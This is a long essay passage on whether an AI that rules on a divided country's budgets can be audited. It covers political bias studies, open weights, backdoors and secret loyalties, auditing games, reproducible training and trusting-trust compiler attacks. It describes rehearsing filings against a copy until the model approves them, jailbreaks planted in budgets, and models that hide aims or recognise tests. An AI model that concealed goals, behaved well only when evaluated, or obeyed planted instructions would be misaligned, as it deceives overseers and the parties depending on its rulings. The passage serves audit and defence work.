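Bias also shows in the answers models give. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, some open-weight and some closed, in 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time and DeepSeek about 36%, while no model from outside China refused more than 2.8%. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22% of the time, against 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo,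 the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. To check whether the Chinese models were simply worse, Pan and Xu looked separately at thirty less sensitive questions, where the gap in refusals was much smaller. They say this does not prove that government rules caused the rest of the gap.

The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek had a political purpose. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and reported that DeepSeek's echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the absolute rates for the V3.1 model as only 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones. The Commerce Secretary,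 Howard Lutnick, said that the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The Delta would distrust a Highlands report on the enforcer much as a Chinese official would distrust NIST's. NIST also used some private benchmarks, which outsiders can't rerun. But the models are public, so a sceptic in Beijing or Geneva can download them, ask other questions and publish a different figure. This goes some way towards the shared evidence that the factions need.

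Models from outside China are slanted too. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from the West, China and Russia with questions about political figures in six languages. It found refusals and omissions in models from all three, mostly tailored to the developer's domestic audience. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically prominent people and judged how favourable each description was. The models differed by region, and the American ones also differed from one another on progressive values.

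These studies are good evidence that testing finds strong, consistent bias on subjects the testers know to check. They are weaker evidence that testers need the weights, because several of the studies questioned closed models in the same way. The weights become important when the tester can't trust the operator or wants to know where a bias is located. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the refusals came from the models or from the companies' filters. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on the status of Taiwan, cites work by Naseh and colleagues that compared DeepSeek's R1 as a service with R1 running locally. This comparison was possible only because R1 can be downloaded. The two versions behaved differently, but some of the censorship was in the model itself, and it carried over to other models trained on R1's answers.

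### How good an open enforcer would be

An open enforcer would not be much less capable than a closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each leading open model's score on a common index and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, put the average gap from January 2026 at four months. The gap is wider in some fields, such as hacking and computer defence, where Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch AI, puts it at six to seven months. Raschka adds that closed labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they have not released.

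An enforcer that judges budgets could easily be three months out of date. The lag matters more because the Delta's lawyers could buy access to a stronger closed model and use it to write their submissions.

Size is a bigger practical obstacle. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, as Willison noted when the company announced it. At one byte per weight, the computers running it must hold 2.8 terabytes in memory. Mozilla found that the best model able to run on a single server scored ten points below the leader on an index of capability, and the best model for a single graphics processor scored twenty-three points below. The Highlands can't get round this by testing a smaller relative of the enforcer, because it might rule differently on the cases that matter.

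### What the file leaves out

Hatta points out that someone who has only the weights cannot even confirm that the training the developer describes produced them. To confirm it, somebody would have to repeat the training and get the same result, which is a separate and much harder task.

The file also doesn't show what is running in the Port. The Highlands can compare hashes (short fingerprints of a file) to confirm that it downloaded the same model as everybody else, but it can't hash the model running in the Port's data centre. Even if the agency loads the right weights, it can add a filter or rewrite the system prompt. DeepSeek's R1 shows that this gap is ordinary. A company can publish a model in good faith and run a service that behaves differently because the service has more software around it.

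Private testing can also miss hidden behavior even when the right file is running. The tests that found slant in Chinese models worked because the slant appeared in a large share of answers, but a backdoor affects answers only when its trigger is present. If the trigger is a word of six random letters, there are about 309 million possibilities. A million test cases with a different word in each would have roughly one chance in three hundred of including it, and the engineers would not know to try six-letter words. A secret loyalty might be even harder to find. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a model capable of scheming could hide its aims from evaluators and pursue them once in use.

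Better tools for looking inside models may narrow the blind spot, but there is a mathematical limit on what they can guarantee. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can hide behaviour that no feasible inspection will find. This is possible in any model if the inspector sees only its answers, and in particular kinds of network even if the inspector has every weight. The proofs rule out a general guarantee that inspection will find a backdoor. Language models trained in the ordinary way are not among those kinds of network, however, so inspectors with the weights might still be able to find a backdoor in an enforcer built like today's models. Goldwasser and colleagues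 conclude that anyone who uses a model from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk.

### Rehearsing for the judge

The objections to publication so far have been that it gives the factions too little. It also gives them an exact copy of their judge, which they might rather not have.

Lawyers have always studied judges, but the published weights let the Delta's drafting office go further and put the same case to a copy of the enforcer ten thousand times before the hearing. The office still wants four hundred men with rifles on the canal, so it writes the order in a thousand ways, calling the men flood wardens, lock-keepers or maintenance staff, and runs each draft through its copy. If the copy lets one draft in a hundred stand, the office has about ten to choose from. It can run each of those another fifty times and file the one the copy approves most often. The enforcer in the Port then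 receives a single plausible order, with no record of the roughly 990 drafts that failed.

A constitution ought to encourage some rehearsal, because people can obey a law more easily when they can predict how a judge will apply it. The Highlands might have asked its copy about the forest wardens, learned that the order would fail, and sent them out without rifles. But a faction can use its copy in the same way to change its wording until the enforcer no longer detects a violation, so publishing the weights cannot help factions comply without also helping them evade the law.

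Some parties would go beyond careful wording and hide instructions to the model in their text. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, warned in September 2025 that if AI allocated funding, people would plant a jailbreak (text that gets a model to drop its rules) and a demand for all the money in as many places as they could, according to ForkLog. A nine-hundred-page budget would give them many places to do so. In NIST's tests, AI agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average twelve times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. This probably has more to do with how DeepSeek trained the model than with its decision to publish the weights. Still, an attacker who has the weights can search for such a weakness offline for months without alerting an operator through failed attempts.

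Once the factions decide to have the weights published, the company also cannot take them back. Suppose the factions discover in the third year that a certain wording gets almost any payroll past the enforcer. They can order a corrected version and keep its weights secret, but everyone still has the old one. If the company made the new version by training the old one a little further, many of the tricks that work on the old version will probably work on the new one. Permanence also protects the factions, since a company that goes bankrupt or changes its mind can't deprive them of their copies.

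If the weights were secret, however, whoever held them could still rehearse. In this country that means the foreign company, the agency in the Port and anyone who manages to steal a copy from either. An official at the agency could run the Port's next budget through the enforcer overnight, and the Highlands would never hear of it. If the enforcer can be fooled, publication at least lets every faction try. For people whose main fear is that the enforcer favours somebody else, a weakness open to every faction is better than one that only a rival can exploit.

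Cryptographers publish their ciphers for a similar reason: they expect the enemy to get hold of the design anyway. But a cipher also has a key, a short secret that its users can replace when it leaks. An enforcer that judges by reading has no equivalent of the key. The nearest thing would be an undisclosed paragraph in the system prompt, which would make rehearsal less reliable but would also mean governing the country partly by a secret law.

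Publishing the weights also gives the factions less equal access than it seems to. Anyone can download the file, but only the Port has a data centre, so at first it could rehearse far more than the others. The Highlands and the Delta could rent computers abroad, but they would then have to trust the foreign owners with their drafts. The company could instead give the weights only to the three factions, which would keep outsiders from rehearsing. But this would also exclude the foreign researchers whose findings all three might believe, and a single leak would make the weights public anyway.

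I would still choose publication over secrecy if those were the only options, because plain bias against one faction is the most likely fault and the easiest for that faction to find with its own copy. But the Highlands would remain vulnerable to the foreign company, which could have trained in a behavior that no test triggered, and to the agency in the Port, which could run something other than the published file. Publication would also make the Highlands vulnerable to the Delta's drafting office.

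## The view that experts can look inside

An enforcer that secretly served the Port would have to work out, case by case, what was good for the Port. Its rulings might hide this reasoning, but the reasoning has to happen somewhere in the model, and anyone who holds the weights can record the model's internal activity while it reads a budget. The study of that activity is called interpretability, and an audit that uses it is a white-box audit. A black-box audit tests only the model's answers, as the Highlands did when it swapped the factions' names.

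### Reading the activity

A language model turns each word of a document into a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, and passes the list through dozens of layers of arithmetic. The list at a given word and layer is called an activation. Activations depend on what the model is reading, while its weights stay the same. When the model reaches the word "wardens", its activations may contain information about the rifles, the disputed border and the faction that filed the order.

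The simplest tool for reading an activation is a linear probe. A researcher collects two kinds of text, for example orders from a superior and requests from a stranger, and records the activations they produce. The researcher then fits a multiplier for each number in the activation, so that the sum of the products is high for superiors and low for strangers. Suppose an activation had only three numbers and the multipliers were 2, 0 and −1. If the name of the Port's governor produces the activation 3, 5, 1, the score is 6 + 0 − 1 = 5. If the name of a similar governor abroad produces 1, 5, 1, the score is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. The texts used to fit the probe mentioned neither governor, so the gap would be a reason to ask whether the enforcer treats the Port's governor as someone to obey.

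A probe detects only what its maker thought to look for, but researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without choosing concepts in advance. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. If they ran the autoencoder on the wardens' order, it might list features for firearms, borders and payrolls. A feature for the Port's revenue would be odd there, since the Port is not a party. The dictionary has gaps because it mostly covers ideas that were common in the text the autoencoder learned from.

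The newest tools give their results in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One copy receives an activation, which is a list of numbers from inside a model, and writes a short description of it. The other reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, so they have to contain information about the activation. After training, the pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

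To test whether the descriptions were related to behaviour, the researchers edited them. In a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted the old and new descriptions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity. The edit worked about half the time, and the couplet then usually ended in "mouse" or "house".

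The descriptions also contain many inventions. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a claim that recurred over several neighbouring words was more likely to be true. An auditor who saw the Port mentioned once in a description of the wardens' case could ignore it, but should investigate if it kept appearing. The tool is also slow. It writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation, and it is impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens. A nine-hundred-page budget has several hundred thousand, so the auditors would have to choose which pages to read this way.

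### One governor against forty

The enforcer will respond differently to the Port than to the other factions even if it is not loyal to the Port. The Port is the capital, so the training text contains more about it, and the enforcer will associate the name with ministries and customs duties. An auditor therefore needs matched controls, meaning names that resemble the Port's in everything except the suspected loyalty.

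The comparison names for the Port's governor might be those of forty governors of similar provinces abroad, about as well known and in office about as long. The auditor inserts each name into the text of the same order, records the probe's score for deference, and ranks the forty-one results. If nothing distinguishes the Port's governor from the others, that name has a one in forty-one chance, or about 2.4%, of ranking first. The auditor can run the same comparison on the rulings and on how often a description of the AI's internal activity mentions obeying or protecting the person named.

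*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay about models that hide their aims, suggests further tests of this kind. An auditor can send the same improper request under the name of each possible principal and compare how often the model complies. The auditor can also measure the probability the model assigns to each name as the end of a sentence such as "my secret loyalty is to". A third test is to impersonate the principal. A loyal model needs some way to recognise whom it serves, so the auditor can plant signs that a filing comes from the Port's governor and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

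Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases in medical models and tested for them with matched cases. One model leaned towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, and another towards lower doses for Asian patients. The cases came in two sets that differed only in whether the patient had the relevant trait, and a bias counted as successfully planted only if the model gave the biased answer with the trait and not without it. An AI agent then tried to discover the biases. Matching is harder for a faction than for a patient, because no other place has the Port's history with the Delta and the Highlands. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove loyalty by itself.

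### A planted secret and four teams

In 2025, Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic gave a model a hidden aim to test whether auditors could discover it. They called this an auditing game. They first trained the model on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 biases in the automatic scoring systems used to train AI. They then trained it to exploit 47 of those biases and conceal that it was doing so. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes because, according to the documents, scoring systems gave such recipes higher scores.

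Four teams tried to find an objective that had been planted in a model, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that failed could only send the model questions. The successful auditors also found the documents that had planted the objective. The result is often taken as evidence for looking inside the model, but four teams and one model are too few to separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

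Later work has used AI agents as the auditors, since an agent can play the game many times without remembering the answer. Sparse autoencoders helped these agents only when the autoencoders' training data included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents the tool that writes descriptions, trained only on general text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without any access to the training data, compared with under 3% with other tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found a description that labelled the chocolate as a known bias of scoring systems.

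A success rate of 12% can still be useful, because auditors can repeat the attempt. If the runs were independent, twenty would give a 92% chance of at least one success. But most of the twenty reports would be wrong, and the auditors would have to work out which to believe.

The experiment also showed that auditors can do worse with more data. Agents with access to only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents with access to all the training data. The agents with full access assumed that the problem came from post-training and spent their time there.

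### Fifty-six more secrets

Testing one model with one hidden behaviour is narrow, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of fourteen hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour in with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used two methods of different strength to train the models not to admit to it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, investigated each model sixteen times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and the run succeeded if any was right.

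| What the agent could use | How often it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| conversation, plus a tool that had the model continue many varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| conversation, plus a tool that had the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| conversation, plus a tool that chose the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| conversation, plus a white-box tool that pushed the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

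The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but on models with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with conversation alone. This was partly because models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and investigating these distracted the agent.

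In one case, a model praised everything that Anthropic's researchers showed it and treated everybody else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this. A tool that made the model write the user's messages helped in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. An auditor could try the same on the enforcer by asking it to write the next petition instead of ruling on one. A model trained to please the Port might keep writing petitions from the Port.

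These results count against the idea that access to the internals settles the matter, though they come from a small agent, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to use the same tools more effectively. Goyal and colleagues found that the value of access depends on what the auditor is trying to detect. They trained their own detectors with different amounts of access, data and computing power. For estimating whether a simple classifier favoured one of two groups, more questions and more computing power helped more than deeper access. Access to internals was decisive for catching a developer who answered the auditor's question with the model's response to a different one.

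An operator could use the same trick on the Highlands, passing the name-swapping test by secretly giving the enforcer the Delta's version of an order whenever the Highlands' auditors submitted their own. The result may not carry over to a large language model, because the classifiers in the experiment were tiny, with only five inputs. But it suggests that a faction should rely on black-box tests to find ordinary bias, and insist on seeing the internals mainly when it suspects that somebody is tampering with the answers.

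### When the enforcer recognises a test

An enforcer that behaved well only for evaluators would have to recognise an evaluation, and current models already show signs of doing so without mentioning it. Anthropic used its description tool on a test of whether Claude deletes important files while programming. The descriptions indicated that the model thought it was being tested 16% of the time, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations with users who had agreed to share them.

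Nobody can directly check what a model takes a situation to be, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure changed as expected. When they rewrote test questions to sound more like real requests, signs that the model recognised a test fell or stayed the same in all eleven sets. When they pushed the model's activity towards the idea of being tested, the signs rose, and when they pushed it away, the signs fell. The measure is still rough. It samples fifty words from each answer and counts the whole answer if one of them shows the sign, and in one test it detected less suspicion than the model had openly expressed.

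This is a reason to use real paperwork in the Highlands. The enforcer may recognize an invented order about an invented canal as a test, but last year's actual orders with only the names changed would look like ordinary work. The auditors could also run the description tool during the tests and give less weight to fair rulings when it shows signs that the enforcer recognized the test.

### How far the laboratories rely on their tools

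Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how a model works. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team has shifted to safety work that should produce results within about eighteen months. A full account has proved difficult, while translating a model's activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors built on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar shift a year earlier, away from what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) calls "ambitious reverse-engineering".

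Lindsey also gives a reason why the enforcer's written opinions may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that does less of its reasoning in writing can more easily give reasons that differ from what decided the case. White-box tools therefore matter more, and they are becoming the main evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is cautious about monitoring in general, and its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

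### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that before any audit the Highlands puts the chance of a secret loyalty at 10%, and that the audit catches 80% of secretly loyal enforcers and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 1,000 enforcers, 100 would be secretly loyal and 900 would be clean. The audit would pass 20 of the loyal ones and 855 of the clean ones. An enforcer that passes would therefore still have a 20 in 875 chance, or about 2.3%, of being secretly loyal.

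If the audit catches only 10% of loyalties, it passes 90 loyal enforcers along with the same 855 clean ones. The chance that an enforcer with a clean report is loyal is 90 in 945, about 9.5%, so the Highlands has learned almost nothing from the audit. The middle rows below use two success rates from AuditBench, the best tool's overall rate and the average rate on the hardest group of models.

| Share of loyalties the audit catches | Chance of a loyalty after a clean report | Chance of a loyalty after a warning |
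|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 58% | 4.7% | 56% |
| 22% | 8.4% | 33% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 18% |

*Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". The table supports this for weak audits. With an 80% catch rate, a clean report would give the Highlands substantial evidence of neutrality, but nobody has shown such a rate against a loyalty that a capable company wanted to hide.

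Even with the best audit in the table, more than a third of warnings are false. But a warning is easier to follow up than a clean report. If the auditors say that the enforcer favours the Port's governor, every faction with the weights can check by running more matched cases. There is no comparable way to show that the enforcer has no such loyalty.

The factions also start with different levels of suspicion. If the Highlands initially puts the chance of a hidden loyalty at 30% and the Port puts it at 1%, a clean report from the best audit lowers those estimates to about 8% and 0.2%. The Port will consider the question settled, but the Highlands could reasonably want another audit. A second clean audit with the same catch rate would bring the original 10% down to about 0.5% if it missed loyalties independently of the first, but two teams using the same tools would tend to miss the same loyalties.

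### A rival who knows the tests

All these catch rates come from secrets that researchers planted, and the planting method affects what the tools find. Other researchers had trained hidden decision rules into 80 models, which lost some of their general ability in the process. Wang and colleagues retrained the models with the same rules but a gentler method. The more general ability a model regained, the better one white-box tool tended to do at recovering its rule. Crude planting can also make auditing too easy, because short, narrow training may leave an obvious mark on the activations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates interpretability tools, calls it unclear whether success on planted behaviours carries over to ones that arise naturally.

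In at least one good case, looking inside a model helped researchers trace a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. Descriptions of its internal activity showed that it was treating the user as a native speaker of the other language well before it replied. These descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. However, nobody had tried to hide the fault from them.

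A company working for the Port would try to get an enforcer with a hidden loyalty past the audit. It could buy or copy the auditors' tools, train the loyalty in, and keep adjusting the enforcer until it passed the company's own audit, then submit only that version. AuditBench tested a milder case, with models trained to resist requests to confess but not the full set of auditing tools, and the average success of audits still fell to 22% on the hardest group. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) lists as an open research question whether an attacker with the auditors' methods could reliably escape detection. The same note, from January, guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in models of the time. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), a position paper, is less hopeful. Its abstract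 reports that people can already train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that escape black-box audits.

Forethought suggests that companies might keep some details of their audits secret from people who could misuse them. This works badly for the three factions, who need to watch each other examine the evidence. Forethought's other suggestion, that the defenders move last, suits them better. The company would hand over the final weights before the auditors chose their tests, and the auditors would publish the tests with the results. The next version of the enforcer would then need new tests.

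The auditors' best answer to a determined rival is that they know roughly whom to suspect. An accidental hidden aim could be almost anything, but a person who plants a loyalty wants it to serve somebody, and the list of likely beneficiaries is short. In this country it would include the three factions and their leaders, the foreign company and its executives, the company's home government, and perhaps a neighbour who wants the mines. It should also include offices, because a loyalty could attach to whoever runs the customs house. Testing whether the enforcer favours any of twenty candidates is much easier than testing whether it has any hidden aim.

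Even with the shorter list, a false alarm is likely. If each of twenty tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The auditors can reduce that to about 5% by accepting only results with a one-in-400 chance of arising by accident, but the ranking test would then need 399 matched governors instead of forty, and the auditors would be more likely to miss subtle loyalties. The rival can also write the same list of twenty and train the enforcer to behave evenly whenever one of those names appears in an obvious test.

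Even so, the rival now has a harder job, because the enforcer must treat the Port like everyone else in every test an auditor might invent after seeing the final weights, and still favour it in the rulings that matter. A bias subtle enough to do both may be too small to be worth planting, unless it stays inactive until a trigger appears. The tools for reading activity are weakest against such backdoors, because an auditor without the trigger records only the activity of a well-behaved model. The proofs about undetectable backdoors also rule out a general solution.

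An audit may also deter attacks even if it would often miss them. A foreign company that depends on its reputation could lose every other customer if one faction caught it, so even a one-in-ten risk might deter it. The same risk would do much less to deter a faction that stood to gain the whole treasury. A company that was caught could also say that the loyalty had arisen by accident, as xAI said of Grok's searches for Musk's opinions, and the activations alone would not disprove this.

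The Highlands should still want the audit, because it makes clumsy tampering risky and gives the factions something definite to argue about. After a clean report, the Highlands is less vulnerable to a careless company, but a patient one could still have passed by rehearsing against the tests. The audit also makes the Highlands vulnerable to the auditors, whoever appoints them, and to the makers of their tools. The agency in the Port could still run a model that the auditors never saw.

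## The view that the making of the enforcer can be checked

A patient company can prepare its enforcer to pass an audit of the finished system, so some researchers would rather check how the company made it. If the Highlands could repeat the training from the declared data and recipe and get exactly the same weights, it would know, without having to find any hidden behaviour, that the company had added nothing in secret. Programmers have been working towards the same guarantee for ordinary software for more than a decade.

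### A compiler with a secret

Programmers write source code that people can read, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the instructions a computer runs. Someone who breaks into the computer that does the translation can add instructions to the binary without changing the source. Debian, Tails and NixOS, three versions of Linux, guard against this with reproducible builds, as Hatta explains. A build is reproducible if everyone who uses the same source and tools gets the same binary, bit for bit. Strangers in several countries can then repeat Debian's translation and compare hashes, so they would soon notice if an intruder on Debian's own server had altered the binary.

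The tools used to make the enforcer would also need checking. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how to hide a trick in a compiler. The attacker changes the compiler so that it adds a secret way in whenever it translates the program that checks passwords. Anybody who read the compiler's source code would notice this change. But compilers usually translate their own source code, so the attacker also makes the compiler detect when it is doing so and insert both tricks into the new copy. The attacker runs the altered source through a clean compiler once, installs the result as the official version, and deletes both tricks from the source. Every compiler that people then build with the official version still contains them, even though the source is clean. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level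 verification or scrutiny" would protect anyone from untrusted code. He could have hidden the trick lower down, even in the instructions built into the chip, where it would be harder to find.

A reproducible build would not have caught him, because everybody who repeated the translation would have used the bugged compiler and got the same bugged binary. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler described a test for this, called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a later doctoral dissertation. Suppose a tester suspects compiler A, whose published source looks clean, and also has an unrelated compiler, B. The tester first uses B to translate A's source. This produces a compiler that does what A's source describes, though its machine instructions differ from A's because B translates differently. The tester then uses this new compiler to translate A's source again. This second translation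 follows A's own rules, so the result should match the official A bit for bit. If somebody planted Thompson's tricks in A, the two won't match, since neither the source nor B would have put the tricks there. B can be a poor compiler, or even one that has been tampered with, as long as nobody planted the same trick in it.

Hatta suggests treating AI training as a kind of compiling, with the data and recipe as the source and the weights as the binary. The comparison helps only if repeating the training with the same data and recipe gives the same weights, and ordinarily it doesn't.

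### Why honest runs disagree

Training consists mostly of multiplying and adding, and computers round as they go because they keep only a limited number of digits. The order of the additions can therefore affect the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first should give −65,503, but the format has no such number, so the computer rounds it to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

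Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips companies use to train AI, add thousands of numbers at once, and different types of GPU group those numbers differently. Badash and colleagues had two NVIDIA chips multiply the same two short lists of numbers. One returned 0 and the other 0.0020.

*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further reasons why the same training run can give different results on different machines. Some chips multiply and add in a single operation and round once, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, but NVIDIA's normally keep them. Chip makers supply different random-number generators, so the same seed (the number from which a generator derives all its draws) produces different starting weights on different chips. Adding machines to a cluster can change the order in which it reads the training documents. Most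 training software has a "deterministic" mode, but that only makes a run repeatable on the same machine.

Each discrepancy is tiny, but every step of training starts from the result of the step before, so the discrepancies build up. If the Highlands repeated the company's run and got slightly different weights, it could not tell whether rounding or tampering had caused the difference. It could decide to ignore small differences, but Badash and colleagues point out that a malicious provider might hide harmful changes among them. Releasing the weights, data and recipe doesn't solve this either. Donaghy and colleagues list Apertus, the Swiss national model, among the models released this way whose training nobody can repeat exactly.

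They settle every such question in advance, the same way for every chip. RepOps, their library of arithmetic operations, always adds numbers in the same order and always rounds twice. It sets near-zero numbers to zero on every chip because Apple's chips do so anyway. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the thousandth draw is the same on any chip. The documents form a single stream whose order depends on the seed and the list of files. Adding machines changes which machine processes a passage, but not the step at which the model is trained on it.

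### Open-1B

In September 2026, Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn, a company that builds systems for distributing AI computing, used these rules to train a language model called Open-1B from start to finish. The model has 1.61 billion weights. They trained it on 400 billion tokens of web pages, computer code and mathematics, using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs for 29.5 days. In each of the 80,957 training steps, every GPU processed its share of the text and calculated how the weights should change to predict that text better. The cluster then added up the 48 results and adjusted the weights once.

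After every training step, the cluster computed a hash of the text used in that step, the weights, and the running averages that influence the next adjustment. Gensyn published the data, the training code, a copy of the model from every hundredth step, the hashes, and a tool for checking them. An auditor's computer loads the state of the model before a step and does the work of the 48 chips one after another, adding up the results in the cluster's order. If the hash matches, that step happened as declared. The auditor can use an NVIDIA graphics card, an Apple laptop or an ordinary processor. Gensyn's own run stopped several times for engineering problems. Each restart repeated some steps, so the engineers could test the method early by comparing the new hashes with the old ones.

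At the speed that Donaghy and colleagues report for eight H100s, a single H100 would need about fifteen minutes to replay a typical step and nearly two and a half years to replay the whole run. They therefore propose that many auditors share the job. The auditors can do this because each step begins exactly where the previous one ended. If one person has confirmed the steps up to 4,200 and a stranger has confirmed the next hundred, together they have confirmed the steps up to 4,300. The published copies are a hundred steps apart, which divides the run into about 810 stretches, each roughly a day's work for one H100 and much longer for a laptop. The auditors would have to assign the stretches, because if 810 volunteers each picked one at random, more than a third of the stretches would go unchecked.

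Rival factions have to be careful about whose reports they count. Anyone can check a report that a step doesn't match by replaying the step, but a false report that it does match goes undetected unless somebody else repeats the work. If the three factions divided the 810 stretches equally, the Highlands would have to trust the Port and the Delta for two-thirds of the enforcer's training. It would do better to check all the stretches itself, which 80 rented H100s could finish in eleven days.

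That is affordable because Open-1B is small. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about 1,700 times as many weights. Repeatable arithmetic is also slow. On the same 48 chips, ordinary optimised software trained the same design about five times as fast, or about 6.7 times as fast when the six seconds a step spent on hashing are included. Gensyn expects to remove most of the hashing time. To save money, Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth of the text used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a standard set of tests, while OLMo 2 1B averaged 31.9. A country might be willing to pay five times as much for a constitutional enforcer it could check, but nobody has yet shown that the method works at the size such an enforcer would need.

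### The library and the missing stage

Gensyn calls RepOps proprietary, which raises Thompson's problem again. The trainer and all the auditors would do their arithmetic with this one library. If somebody had hidden a backdoor in it, such as a slightly wrong answer whenever a particular pattern of numbers came up, every replay would reproduce the error and every hash would match.

Wheeler's answer would work here too. Once the rules for ordering and rounding are fixed, two correct libraries must agree to the last bit. Programmers who had never seen RepOps could therefore write a second library to those rules and replay a few thousand steps with both. If the results differed, at least one library would be faulty. Badash and colleagues have built part of what this needs. Their open code runs on an ordinary processor and exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of three families of NVIDIA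 chips, including some on matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, without changing how the chips work. The auditor only has to know which chip the trainer used. But the code covers matrix multiplication in only three number formats. Open-1B did most of its multiplications in a fourth, 8-bit whole numbers, and a training step includes many other operations, so the factions would still have to commission code for the rest.

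A larger gap is that Gensyn's record covers only pretraining, while the enforcer would get most of its values in post-training. The Highlands could replay all 80,957 steps and learn nothing about how the company had turned the resulting model into a judge.

Parts of post-training would be easy to add. Training on example answers uses the same arithmetic, and an earlier version of RepOps has already handled it. People's ratings of the model's answers are harder, because nobody can rerun a person's judgment. The company would have to publish the ratings and treat them as data, and the factions could then at least see who had marked down which ruling. If another AI model did the rating, the company would have to publish that model too, and the factions would want to know how it was made.

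The factions could start from an existing open model and replay only the post-training, which might be cheaper. That would cover the stage where a bias towards the Port is easiest to introduce, but they would still have to trust whoever trained the original model. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors that survive further training, so the factions could not count on their own post-training to remove a backdoor from the original.

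### How many steps to replay

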